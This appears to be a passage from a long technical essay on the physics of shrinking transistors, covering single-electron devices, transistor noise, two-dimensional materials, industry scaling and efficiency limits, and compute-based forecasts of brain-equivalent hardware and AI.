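Wires account for much of a chip's energy use, but Boahen's argument about noise concerns the transistors. Two kinds of experiment are relevant to it. Some groups have built devices designed to pass electrons one at a time. Others have made ordinary transistors as small as they could, or measured how much a single trapped electron disturbs them.

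### Coulomb blockade

A single-electron device contains an island, a tiny piece of conducting material with insulation around it. Electrons can reach the island only by tunnelling. Each one that arrives adds a negative charge, which repels the next. Likharev (1999), in *Single-Electron Devices and Their Applications*, measures the strength of this effect by the charging energy,

E = e²/C,

where e is the charge of an electron and C is the island's capacitance. Smaller islands have less capacitance and therefore a higher charging energy. If this energy is far above kT and the applied voltage is too low to supply it, no further electron can enter. Physicists call this Coulomb blockade.

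Each barrier around the island must also have a resistance well above about 6,500 ohms, a value that comes from quantum mechanics. With a lower resistance, an electron's wave spreads across the barrier, and the island no longer holds a whole number of electrons.

A single-electron transistor has an island between a source and a drain, with a barrier on each side and a gate nearby. The gate's pull on the island can vary smoothly, although electrons arrive only whole. If the pull is equivalent to a charge Q and the island holds n extra electrons, the electrostatic energy is

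W = (ne − Q)²/2C.

At Q = 0, adding an electron takes an energy of e²/2C, so the current is blocked. At Q = e/2, the energy is the same with no extra electrons as with one, so an electron can enter from the source and leave through the drain, and current flows. At Q = e, the current is blocked again, with one extra electron on the island. As the gate voltage rises, the current therefore turns on and off once for each electron added, whereas the current in a MOSFET keeps rising.

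### The size needed at room temperature

Likharev's rule is that most single-electron effects need an energy of at least 10 kT. Digital logic needs about 100 kT, because it must avoid nearly all random tunnelling. At room temperature kT is 0.026 electronvolts (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains by crossing 1 volt), so these thresholds are 0.26 and 2.6 electronvolts.

A conducting sphere of diameter d in empty space has a capacitance of 2πε₀d, where ε₀ is a physical constant. Its charging energy in electronvolts is 2.9 divided by its diameter in nanometres. A 10-nanometre sphere has a charging energy of 11 kT, and a 1-nanometre sphere 111 kT.

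Real islands have lower charging energies than this because the material around them adds capacitance. Inside silicon dioxide, the usual insulator, the 10-nanometre sphere would have a charging energy of only about 3 kT. Likharev estimates close to 0.1 electronvolts, or 4 kT, for real islands just under this size. At that energy, some single-electron effects are already visible at room temperature, though blurred. In islands of around 1 nanometre, quantum confinement helps to compensate by giving an electron kinetic energy, which can exceed the charging energy.

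Theodore Fulton and Gerald Dolan made the first single-electron transistor in 1987. Early devices had islands about 100 nanometres across and worked only below 1 kelvin. By 1999 several groups had made devices that worked at room temperature. Likharev lists energies of 0.15 electronvolts (6 kT) for a silicon island, 0.13 for a carborane molecule and 0.12 for a titanium island. The highest, 1 electronvolt (39 kT), came from a niobium film oxidised with the tip of a scanning probe. None of these devices reached the 100 kT required for logic.

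### What stopped single-electron logic

Even islands smaller than a nanometre would not have solved the problem of background charge. Any stray charge nearby, such as an impurity or a trapped electron, affects the island just as the gate does. An effect equivalent to half an electron's charge can turn a transistor on when it should be off.

Likharev estimated how many devices stray charges would disrupt by assuming 10 billion such charges per square centimetre, which he considered very optimistic. About one in 1,000 devices with 1-nanometre islands would then have its switching point shifted by more than a tenth of a period. A chip with 10^11 devices would have about 100 million bad ones. Devices with larger islands are more likely to be affected because more stray charges lie within range. If the sensitive area grows as the square of the island's width, about a tenth of devices with 10-nanometre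 islands would be affected.

Adjusting each device once at the factory would not solve the problem of background charge, because the charges move. Impurities migrate and traps release their electrons, as Wasshuber points out in *Random Background Charge*. Wasshuber considered background charge a worse problem than room-temperature operation. Likharev saw a slight chance that the problem would disappear in the smallest devices. A very small island attracts a nearby impurity so strongly that the impurity might move onto the island's surface, where a tunnelling electron would cancel its charge. There was some evidence of this in larger particles, but Likharev knew of no detailed experiment.

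Differences in size and shape cause a similar spread. Korotkov (1999), in *Single-electron logic and memory devices*, notes that the gaps between an electron's energy levels scale as the inverse square or cube of the island's width. An island 10% too narrow therefore has gaps 23% to 37% too large. For an island 1 nanometre wide, a 10% error in width is about half the width of a silicon atom.

Logic gates also need voltage gain, so that a small change at the input produces a larger change at the output. Without gain, signals fade as they pass from one logic gate to the next. According to Korotkov, the gain of a single-electron transistor is at most its gate capacitance divided by the smaller of its two barrier capacitances. Heat reduces the gain further. Designers can raise the limit by increasing the gate capacitance, but this also increases the island's total capacitance, which lowers the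 charging energy.

Finally, the transistors never turn off properly. Likharev estimates that each would leak about 10^-7 watts at room temperature. A chip with 10^11 of them on a square centimetre would produce 10 kilowatts of heat, over ten times what the best water-cooling experiment removed. The transistors also pass little current when on, so charging a wire only 100 micrometres long would take about a nanosecond.

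Some designs avoid the leakage by representing each bit as the position of one electron. But these circuits have no simple wires, so a signal can travel only by passing from cell to cell. This is a serious drawback for a machine that uses most of its energy on communication.

Single-electron transistors now serve mainly as charge detectors in quantum computing experiments. *Design and Modeling of the Charge Readout of a SiMOS Quantum Dot* (2026) calls them the technology of choice for reading out one type of quantum bit, but lists noise, thermal blurring, manufacturing variation and the large number of control voltages as drawbacks. In *Automated tuning and characterization of single-electron and single-hole transistor charge sensors*, Van Osch, Paurevic and colleagues (2025) present a procedure that automatically finds the right voltages for each device. They tested it at 1.5 kelvin and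 below. In work on warmer devices, *Observation of Quantum Coulomb Blockade Facilitated by P-Donor Molecules in Silicon Nano-Transistor* (2025) reports adding electrons one by one to small clusters of phosphorus atoms, which hold electrons more tightly than single atoms do.

### Single-electron memories

Single-electron devices were more promising for memory than for logic. A memory chip can use them in its storage cells and ordinary transistors everywhere else, as Yano, Ishii and colleagues at Hitachi argued in *Single-Electron Memory for Giga-to-Tera Bit Storage* (1999). Only the ordinary transistors then have to drive long wires.

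The Hitachi group used a very thin silicon film whose natural grains were smaller than anything the lithography of the time could produce. When one grain captures an electron, the charge reduces the current through the grains beside it, and a circuit can read this change as a stored bit. The cells worked at room temperature. The group presented a 64-bit array in 1996 and a 128-megabit chip in 1998.

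Likharev observed that Hitachi had not announced what fraction of the bits worked. He saw no hope for practical memories of this kind, because nobody controls the shapes of the grains. Hitachi responded by storing several electrons per bit, reading each bit back after writing it, and rewriting it if necessary. Using more electrons makes the cells more reliable but also more like ordinary flash memory, which stores charge on an isolated piece of silicon.

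Likharev preferred a hybrid that stores 10 to 20 electrons on a larger island and reads them with a single-electron transistor. As the electrons arrive, the transistor's current rises and falls several times. Background charge shifts the starting point of this oscillation but does not stop it, so the circuit still reads the bit correctly. Because the design tolerates some random tunnelling, a 3-nanometre island would be small enough to work at room temperature. A prototype worked at low temperature.

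Researchers have recently returned to single-electron memories, using other materials. *Chinese chip stores data with a single electron, breaking AI memory bottleneck* (Shi, July 2026) describes a flash chip from Fudan University in which a layer of graphene (a single sheet of carbon atoms) keeps the electrons from escaping.

### Why a small MOSFET is not a single-electron transistor

Likharev explained that shrinking a MOSFET does not by itself turn it into a single-electron transistor. A MOSFET shows no immediate single-electron effects even if its channel contains less than one electron on average, because the channel has no high barriers at its ends. The resistance between the channel and its contacts is typically far below 6,500 ohms, so the electrons' waves extend into the source and drain, and the channel is not the isolated island that Coulomb blockade requires.

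A recent experiment shows what it takes to produce one. Leclerc, Rohrbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Gate-defined quantum dot and charge noise analysis in a Forksheet transistor*, tested a silicon transistor with a 14-nanometre gate. A forksheet is a proposed successor to current designs, in which an insulating wall lets manufacturers place neighbouring transistors closer together. At room temperature the device worked as a normal transistor. At 0.01 kelvin and a low gate voltage, it showed Coulomb blockade, and the group could add electrons one at a time, starting from none. The barriers came from short gaps between the heavily doped source and drain and the channel. (Dopants are the impurities that manufacturers add to silicon.)

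The average charging energy was 9.7 millielectronvolts, about 0.4 kT at room temperature. It would have to be 27 times higher to meet Likharev's 10 kT condition at that temperature. The transistor can therefore work as an ordinary switch in a computer and still behave as a single-electron device when cooled enough. Low gain would probably not be its main weakness as a single-electron device, since the gate accounted for 94% of the island's capacitance.

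Making the channel shorter also lets electrons tunnel straight from source to drain. An ideal transistor at 50 kelvin needs 10 millivolts at the gate to change its current tenfold, but the forksheet needed 26, and further cooling barely lowered that figure. Leclerc and colleagues thought direct tunnelling was the likely reason. Zhirnov and colleagues' two-well model predicts this leakage for thin barriers.

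### Random telegraph noise

The trapped charge in Boahen's argument is the problem for small MOSFETs. Each time a defect in the gate insulator captures or releases an electron, the transistor's current jumps between two levels, an effect called random telegraph noise. Yano and colleagues pointed out that it has much in common with their memory cell, in which the trapping is deliberate. In a large transistor, the jumps from many defects combine into continuous noise that is strongest at low frequencies, known as 1/f noise. A very small transistor may have only one or two active defects, so each jump can be seen separately. In the forksheet, one defect that switched about once every ten seconds dominated the noise.

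In 2009 Jason Campbell of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) concluded that the usual explanation of this noise "must be wrong". According to that explanation, the elastic tunnelling model, electrons tunnel between the channel and the defect without losing energy, and the jumps should become more frequent as transistors shrink. Campbell's group measured progressively smaller transistors and found that the frequency stayed the same.

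Campbell, Yu and colleagues (2009) found in *Large random telegraph noise in sub-threshold operation of nano-scale nMOSFETs* that random telegraph noise, the random jumps in a transistor's current, gets worse as the channel shrinks and dominates the low-frequency noise below the threshold voltage. NIST warned that this could hold back low-power chips. In *Physical Model for Random Telegraph Noise Amplitudes and Implications*, Southwick, Cheung and colleagues (2012), who included some of the same researchers, modeled the size of the jumps and linked it to the device's dimensions and other properties, some of which designers can adjust.

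The best statistics come from *Investigation of Low Frequency Noise in CryoCMOS devices*, in which Catapano, Varanasi and colleagues (2025) measured an array of 2,500 nominally identical transistors at temperatures from 300 down to 5 kelvin. The transistors, made in a commercial 28-nanometre process, had channels 90 nanometres wide and 28 nanometres long. The group recorded each transistor's current for 1.1 seconds at several gate voltages and used a machine-learning program to find jumps in it.

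At room temperature, one trapped electron shifted the threshold voltage by 2.1 millivolts on average. If current flowed evenly through the channel, the shift would have been only 0.89 millivolts. The usual explanation is that randomly placed dopant atoms make the channel uneven, so near the threshold the current follows a few easy paths, and a trap directly above one of them shifts the threshold more than a trap elsewhere. The group also found no link between the size of a jump and its timing, which is further evidence against the elastic tunnelling model.

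For digital logic, 2.1 millivolts is very little compared with a supply of about 700. But the shifts follow an exponential distribution, so a few are much larger than the average. The chance that a trap causes a shift of more than x millivolts is exp(−x/2.1). If a chip has 10^11 transistors with one such trap each, the largest shift should be around

2.1 × ln(10^11) ≈ 53 millivolts.

This assumes that the distribution measured on 2,500 transistors holds for events millions of times rarer. A 53-millivolt shift would change a gate's speed more often than its output. But it could flip a low-voltage memory cell whose mismatched transistors had already used up most of its noise margin.

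Analog circuits that run below the threshold, like Mead's, are more sensitive to this noise. A shift of 2.1 millivolts changes their current by about 8%, and a shift of 53 millivolts changes it by a factor of more than 7. Boahen's remedy therefore uses transistors in the range where this noise is worst, and depends on adding up enough of them for the errors to average out.

### Dopants and nanosheets

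A small volume of silicon contains few dopant atoms, so their number varies a lot by chance. At a typical concentration of 5 × 10^18 per cubic centimetre, a cube 20 nanometres wide holds about 40 of them, and this number typically varies by its square root, about 6, or 16%. A 10-nanometre cube holds about 5, with a variation of 45%. This variation gives each transistor a different threshold voltage, even without trapped charge.

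Designers can avoid much of this variation by leaving the channel undoped and using the shape of the gate to control it. Likharev's review already included calculations for such a transistor, with gates on both sides of the channel and enough dopant atoms in the source and drain to keep variation there small. FinFETs and nanosheet transistors follow the same principle. A nanosheet transistor has one or more flat strips of silicon, with the gate wrapped all the way around each strip.

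Asanovski, Veloso and colleagues (2026), in *Wafer-Level 1/f Noise Characterization of Scaled P-Type Nanosheets*, checked whether the new nanosheet shape makes noise worse. At imec, a Belgian research centre, they measured 94 transistors, each with a 19-nanometre gate and two sheets 17 nanometres wide and 6.5 nanometres thick. The density of traps was about the same as in large flat transistors with the same insulator. They concluded that the insulator's quality determines the noise, and that treatments that improve the insulator in flat transistors should also help nanosheets.

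Even with equal trap density, smaller transistors are noisier, because noise power is inversely proportional to gate area. Each sheet has about 900 square nanometres of gate around it, compared with a million for the flat transistors, so its voltage fluctuations are about 33 times larger. Its gate area is 2.8 times smaller than that of Catapano and colleagues' transistors. If the average shift grew by the same factor, it would be about 6 millivolts, and the largest shift among 10^11 traps would be around 150 millivolts. The undoped channel should make the real figures lower.

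Thin wires are closer to the single-lane channel Boahen describes. In a single silicon nanowire with an 18-nanometre gate, one defect changed the current by up to 60%. Below the threshold, a 24-millivolt shift in threshold voltage can cut the current by that much. The measurement supports Boahen's mechanism, but a digital circuit can overcome such a shift with a higher gate voltage, which uses more energy.

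### The smallest working transistors

Experimental silicon transistors now have much shorter gates than transistors in production. In 2024 Intel made silicon ribbon transistors, its version of nanosheets, with gates 6 nanometres long, according to Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era*. In some of them the silicon was 1.7 nanometres thick, or about eight atoms, Semiconductor Digest reported. Thinner silicon helps the gate control the channel, but thinning it below about 4 nanometres brought little further benefit.

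The result supports a calculation that Likharev reported in 1999, when many engineers believed that silicon transistors would stop being useful below about 30 nanometres. The calculation predicted that undoped transistors would keep the gain needed for logic down to about 8 nanometres, and that a 6-nanometre transistor could still switch its current by a factor of 10^8. Intel described the performance at 6 nanometres as excellent.

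Carbon nanotubes are rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms about a nanometre wide, so a transistor channel made from one is thin without any etching. In 2017 Lian-Mao Peng's group at Peking University made nanotube transistors with 5-nanometre gates. The largest well-known nanotube circuit is RV16X-NANO, a 16-bit processor that Max Shulaker's group at MIT built in 2019 from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors. Its channels were over a micrometre long. Some nanotubes conduct like metals and never turn off. Purification does not remove all of them, so the group designed the logic to tolerate those that remained.

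Two-dimensional materials are sheets one molecular layer thick. The most common is molybdenum disulphide, a layer of molybdenum atoms between two layers of sulphur. In 2016 Ali Javey's group at Berkeley made a molybdenum disulphide transistor with a gate length of 1 nanometre, using a nanotube as the gate. Researchers at Chalmers and Stanford have since shrunk transistors of this kind to very small sizes without losing performance, according to Evertiq's *Ny studie* (2026).

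These materials are also moving onto industrial equipment. In June 2026 imec, the chipmaker TSMC and the equipment maker ASML presented two-dimensional transistors on standard 300-millimetre wafers, with neighbouring gates 50 nanometres apart, close to the 48-nanometre spacing of imec's silicon nanosheets. *ASML, TSMC and imec present 300mm integration route* (Semiconductor Today) reports that the group made both types of transistor that low-power logic needs, n-type from molybdenum disulphide and p-type from tungsten compounds. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reports that the gates were 28 nanometres long and 94% of the devices worked. A Chinese start-up has opened a pilot line for two-dimensional chips on smaller, 8-inch wafers and is aiming for the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process by 2029, according to *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D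 chips* (Jiang, 2026).

Complete circuits are much less advanced. *A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor based on two-dimensional semiconductors*, a 2025 paper from a group at Fudan University, describes a processor with 5,900 molybdenum disulphide transistors. According to the Chinese industry site Laoyaoba, the previous record was 115, set in Vienna in 2017. The processor used 0.43 milliwatts at a clock speed of 1 kilohertz, or about 73 picojoules per transistor per cycle. That is over 300,000 times the energy of the 0.2-femtojoule logic signal on the silicon roadmap. The processor used only n-type transistors. *A complementary two-dimensional material-based one instruction set computer* presents a simpler machine that combines n-type and p-type transistors, as silicon chips do.

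### From one transistor to billions

A working transistor with a 1-nanometre gate proves that such a device is physically possible, but it gives almost no information about the failure rate, which determines whether anyone can build a chip from such devices. Even if all 100 transistors in a test work, the true failure rate could be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 3 billion failures on a chip with 10^11 transistors.

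Even a low failure rate per transistor can leave few circuits free of faults. If 94% of transistors work and failures are independent, only about one 100-transistor circuit in 500 has no bad transistor. The Fudan group did far better, with 99.77% of its test inverters working. Each inverter has two transistors, and the group's processor has as many transistors as 2,950 inverters. At the same failure rate, and again assuming independent failures, only about one processor in 900 would have no faults. The group did produce a working processor, so its faults may have been clustered in certain parts of the wafer. A processor with a billion transistors at the same failure rate would have more than a million faulty transistor pairs.

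These failures may have nothing to do with noise. A torn film or a poor contact also stops a transistor from working, and better manufacturing can fix both. Yield figures from a new process are therefore weak evidence for or against Boahen's view that small transistors are inherently unreliable.

Transistors that all work can still differ too much from one another. Asanovski and colleagues found that the threshold voltages of their nanosheet transistors followed a bell curve. The most extreme of 94 transistors typically lies about 2.5 standard deviations from the average, while the most extreme of 10^11 lies almost 7 away. If the standard deviation were 20 millivolts, a designer who saw deviations of up to 50 millivolts among 94 transistors in the laboratory would have to allow for about 135 millivolts on a chip with 10^11.

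Even that calculation assumes that the bell curve holds far beyond the measured range. Asanovski and colleagues rejected a bell curve for another property of the same 94 transistors, the gate voltage needed to change the current tenfold. The curve seemed to fit, but its lower tail included values below 60 millivolts, the minimum that heat allows at room temperature.

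## The industry record: what scaling delivered and how forecasts fared

Production chips are better evidence of what scaling can deliver than laboratory demonstrations are. A research group can demonstrate a 6-nanometre gate with a handful of good transistors, but a manufacturer needs 100 billion working transistors at a price customers will pay.

### Density, size and voltage

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's newest AI processor, Rubin, has 336 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. That makes 27 doublings in 55 years, or one about every two years, which is the rate Moore predicted in 1975.

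Some of this growth came from making chips bigger, and Rubin is two chips in one package. Three single chips give a better measure of density.

| | Intel 4004 (1971) | Pentium Pro (1996 version) | Nvidia H100 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 2,300 | 5.5 million | 80 billion |
| Area | 12 mm² | 195 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Transistors per mm² | 190 | 28,000 | 98 million |
| Supply voltage | 15 V | 3.3 V | about 0.7 V |

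Transistor density rose about 500,000-fold from the 4004 to the H100, doubling every 2.7 years. Switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage from 3.3 volts to about 1 volt by the mid-2000s cut switching energy by a factor of 11. Voltage reductions since then have cut it by only another factor of 2.

Density now grows much more slowly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, is mass-producing chips with its "2 nm" process, N2. Gianfagna (2024), in *TSMC Unveils the World's Most Advanced Logic Technology at IEDM*, reports that N2 fits at least 1.15 times as much on a chip as the previous 3 nm process and uses 30% less power at the same speed. TSMC promises over 20% more logic density from its next process, A14, in 2028. A variant called A13 will save another 6% of the area in 2029, according to TSMC (2026). Together, A14 and A13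 would make chips about 28% denser than N2 within four years, while Moore's law would make them four times as dense. At the planned rate, one doubling would take about 11 years.

Transistors have nearly stopped shrinking. Intel's 2011 process had 26-nanometre gates, and IBM's 2021 design has 12-nanometre gates. TechInsights' *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* explains that at the 3 nm generation, a shorter gate would lose control of the channel. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) points out that neighbouring gates are about 48 nanometres apart in that generation, and that the industry's 2022 roadmap projects a distance of 38 nanometres in 2037.

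This neither supports nor refutes the prediction that about 4% of the smallest transistors would fail. TSMC has made working N2 test chips with more than 3 billion logic gates, which would be impossible at a 4% failure rate, but N2 has no single-lane transistors. Nanosheets are typically 15 to 70 nanometres wide, which is wide enough for electrons to pass a trapped charge. Manufacturers stopped narrowing the channel before they reached the sizes that worried Boahen.

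### The price of a transistor

Moore's original forecast was about cost, and the fall in cost may already have ended. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives release prices of $5,700 for Nvidia's P100 in 2016 and $34,000 for the H100 in 2022. The P100 had 15.3 billion transistors, and buyers paid roughly 40 cents per million transistors for both chips. These prices include memory and Nvidia's profit, which has grown, so the manufacturing cost per transistor may still have fallen somewhat. In 2023 Milind Shah of Google presented figures in which that cost had been flat since the 28 nm generation of about 2012.

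The H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, even though the price per transistor hardly changed, so the gain came from getting more arithmetic out of each transistor. A large part of it came from using less precise numbers. Halving the number of bits per number roughly doubles a chip's speed, and AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

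### Better transistors or better designs

Frank and Edwards compared two supercomputers, each once ranked first in the world, to estimate how much progress came from lower switching energy and how much from architecture, meaning the design of the processors and the system. ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories, did 1.26 million operations per joule in 1997. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, did 52 billion in 2022, about 41,600 times as many. Over the same period, the least energy needed to switch a gate fell by a factor of 200, from about 1 femtojoule to about 5 attojoules. They credited the remaining factor of 208 to architecture.

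Their process labels for ASCI Red and Frontier, the machines at either end of the range, are wrong. They list ASCI Red as a 250 nm machine, but in 1997 it used Pentium Pro processors made on a 350 nm process, and it got 250 nm chips only in a 1999 upgrade. They list Frontier as "3 nm", but its graphics processors are made on TSMC's 6 nm process and its central processors on a 7 nm one.

The two errors roughly cancel, so the gain from devices is still 200- to 300-fold. A gate made with the older process had more capacitance and ran at a higher voltage, so ASCI Red's gates probably used two or three times the stated energy. TSMC claimed power savings of 25% to 30% for each of the two steps from the 6 nm generation to 3 nm, so Frontier's gates probably used about twice the stated energy. The labels cause a larger error in the claimed 6,900-fold increase in density, which is just (250/3)². Transistor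 counts and chip areas give an increase of about 1,400-fold.

Even the equal split may overstate the devices' contribution. The 5-attojoule figure excludes the wires, which use most of the energy of a real logic signal and improve more slowly than transistors. If wires count as part of the manufacturing technology, that technology improved less than 200-fold, and design accounts for more of the gain.

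Much of the design gain came from reducing work other than arithmetic. A Pentium Pro used a great deal of energy selecting which instruction to run next. Frontier's graphics processors apply each instruction to many numbers at once, which spreads that overhead over many operations. Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, attributes the success of specialised chips to lower control overhead and more efficient parallelism. Mead reports that special-purpose digital chips, which keep data close to where they use it, have cut the energy for the same operation by factors of 10 to 1,000. So designers did not need analog circuits to remove a large part of the waste that Mead complained about in 1990.

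Energy efficiency, measured in operations per joule, doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards, according to studies by Jonathan Koomey that Ho and colleagues cite. The performance of the fastest supercomputers grew about 460-fold per decade until 2013 and has grown about 28-fold per decade since. Frank and Edwards think this slowdown was a delayed effect of clock speeds levelling off around 2005, which appeared once designers had run out of other ways to increase performance.

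Epoch AI reports that the energy efficiency of AI chips improves by roughly 40% a year and doubles about every 2.7 years. These figures do not agree, since growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency in 2.1 years, and a 2.7-year doubling is growth of 29% a year. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020. That is a gain of about 32% a year, which is closer to 29% than to 40%.

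TSMC itself claims a larger gain, more than 140-fold in "energy-efficient compute" between its 28 nm process and N2. Seven generations that each cut power by 30% would give about a 12-fold gain. Some earlier generations saved more than that, but the 140-fold figure probably also includes design improvements.

### What the roadmaps promise

Industry roadmaps have predicted the end of transistor shrinking several times. The 2015 roadmap predicted that by 2021 making transistors smaller would no longer be economical and manufacturers would stack them instead, according to Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016). A white paper for the next roadmap moved the date to about 2024 and predicted that channels would stop shrinking at around 12 nanometres, according to Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*. In imec's 2026 roadmap, gate spacing stops shrinking in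 2030, Tom's Hardware reports. The predicted date keeps moving, but gate spacing has changed so little in the meantime that the earlier forecasts were not far off.

The next big gain in density should come from the complementary FET (CFET), which stacks the n-type and p-type transistors that now sit side by side in a logic gate. TSMC built a working CFET inverter in 2024, as Semiconductor Digest reported, and has since made a test circuit of around 1,000 transistors, according to TrendForce.

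CFETs are also late. An earlier imec roadmap, described in Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*, scheduled them for 2028 with the A10 generation. Imec now plans them for the following generation, A7, and nanosheets stay in use for about seven more years under the 2026 roadmap. By 2038 imec hopes to have gates 39 nanometres apart in rows of circuits 50 nanometres high, down from 42 and 64 nanometres two or three years earlier. This would raise density by about 38%.

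Backside power delivery moves the power wires to the back of the silicon, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. TSMC's first process to use it, A16, has slipped to 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). A second, A12, should follow in 2029.

Other plans put more silicon in each package. TSMC intends to make packages in 2028 with about ten large processor chips and 20 stacks of memory. In 2029 it plans to bond one A14 chip directly onto another, with 1.8 times as many connections per unit area as two bonded N2 chips. TSMC is also putting optical links inside the package and expects them to use half as much energy as optical modules on the circuit board. These measures shorten the path between memory and processor, in line with the theory of wiring, though two layers of logic are far fewer than in Boahen's stack.

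Heat limits how much of this extra silicon can work at once. Frank and Edwards calculated from the 2022 roadmap that a chip of fixed area could do up to 14.6 times as much work in 2037, but only if its power rose eightfold. A 700-watt chip with the H100's area would then need 5,600 watts, or nearly 690 watts per square centimetre, close to the 790 that the best experimental water cooling removed. At constant power, the clock speed would have to fall from 3.18 GHz to 440 MHz, and the chip would do only about twice as much work as in 2022.

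### How much efficiency is left

Ho and colleagues, who were all at the research group Epoch AI at the time, estimated the limit for conventional digital chips. They added the energy used by transistors and wires:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

Here Q is the energy per transistor switch (3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules), N the number of switches per operation (30 to 3,000), C the capacitance of a metre of wire (a tenth of today's value up to today's value), L the length of wire per switch (12.5 to 190 nanometres), and V the voltage (0.1 to 0.6 volts). They gave each quantity the wide range shown in parentheses, drew random values from these ranges many times, and looked at the results.

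The central estimate of the limit was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, or 0.2 femtojoules each. Assuming that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, this leaves room for a 207-fold improvement over the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction, so the possible improvement ranges from roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold. Wires set the limit more often than transistors do.

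By the same conversion, an 8-bit operation at the limit would take about 0.85 femtojoules. That is less than the lowest estimate for a synaptic event, 1 femtojoule, and about 1/34 of Frank and Edwards' figure of 29 femtojoules. It is also far below the 22 to 32 femtojoules at which they expected conventional chips to stop.

The two estimates differ because they rest on different engineering assumptions. Frank and Edwards kept today's overhead for wires and fan-out and asked how much the transistors could improve. Ho and colleagues allowed transistors as little as 2.5 nanometres apart, whereas imec plans a spacing of 39 nanometres in 2038. Ho and colleagues also counted only the wires inside the arithmetic unit, so their model does not account for fetching numbers from memory. Their figure is better read as an upper limit for arithmetic than as a forecast for whole machines.

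Epoch AI does not appear to have revised the estimate, and later work still relies on it. One example is Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which adds that technology approaching the Landauer limit could improve on today's chips by about a million times in total. Epoch AI's estimated limit is still about 340 times higher than the efficiency of a planned data centre using new chips. According to NVIDIA, this 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin processors will do 1.4 × 10^21 dense four-bit operations a second, which is 1.4 × 10^13 per joule.

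### Forecasts of brain-equivalent hardware

Several writers used Moore's law to predict when computers would match the brain. They all had to choose a figure for the brain's speed first.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. In the 1998 version of his argument, he estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions per second to detect edges and motion as the retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, which gives 10^14 instructions per second. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil instead multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a range that covered Moravec's figure and a more cautious one.

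| Forecast | Brain's operations per second | Predicted date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million machine before 2010; $1,000 computer by 2030 | 2003; 2020 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | cheap machines in the 2020s | met for speed, not for memory |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 | 2004–2008 for the lower figure, 2015–2024 for the higher | 2005; 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | supercomputer by 2010; $1,000 of hardware by about 2020 | 2013; not yet |

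The 2003 machine was System X, a cluster of Apple computers that Virginia Tech assembled for about $5 million. Sony's PlayStation 5, which cost $500 in 2020, met the second half of Moravec's 1988 forecast ten years early. Except for Moravec's, the other dates in the table's last column show when a supercomputer first reached the speed on a standard test.

Kurzweil's forecast for cheap hardware is the one that clearly missed. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a $2,000 graphics card from 2025, does about 8 × 10^14 simple 8-bit operations a second. That is one twenty-fourth of the capacity he forecast, at twice the price and five years late. Kurzweil had assumed that capacity per dollar would double every year. He had also set a demanding target of 200 calculations a second per connection, which is over 1,000 times Lennie's estimate of how often a cortical neuron fires.

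Forecasts of raw speed were generally good, but most left out memory. Moravec's 1998 article included it, allowing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, or 100 terabytes. The RTX 5090 reaches Moravec's 10^14 operations a second but has 32 gigabytes of memory, about 1/3,000 of his figure.

Predictions of an early end to progress did worse. Kish expected noise to break Moore's law by about 2010. Mead estimated that a digital machine as fast as the brain, which he put at 10^16 operations a second, would need 10 megawatts. A Rubin data centre needs about 1.4 kilowatts for that many 8-bit operations a second, 7,000 times less. Mead was thinking of the more complicated operations of a general-purpose microprocessor, which explains some of the difference, but he clearly underestimated what digital designers could do.

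### From brain estimates to forecasts of AI

Supercomputers matched the brain's speed in 2011, when they passed 10^16 operations a second, but nothing they ran came close to human abilities in general. Later forecasts therefore covered the computing needed to train an AI system as well as to run one.

The best-known of these forecasts is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, on when AI might transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra took Carlsmith's brain estimate, centred on 10^15 operations a second, and assumed that an AI system would need about ten times as much to run. She then estimated the computing needed for training in several ways, which she called biological anchors. The lowest estimate treats a person's first 32 years, or a billion seconds, as the training run, which at 10^15 operations a second comes to 10^24 operations. The highest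 adds up the activity of every nervous system in the history of evolution, about 10^41 operations. Cotra gave about two-thirds of the weight to methods in between, which estimate how much training a network running at roughly the brain's speed would need if it learned as the neural networks of 2020 did.

Finally, Cotra estimated when someone could afford it, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and growing budgets. She estimated a 50% chance by about 2050, and in 2022 she moved that date to about 2040.

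An error in the brain estimate shifts the forecast date. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing as Carlsmith estimated, training takes at least ten times as much too. With computing per dollar doubling every 2.5 years, the rate in both Cotra's report and Epoch AI's data, cheaper hardware alone would take about eight years to make up a tenfold difference. Larger budgets would shorten that time, and budgets have grown much faster than hardware has improved.

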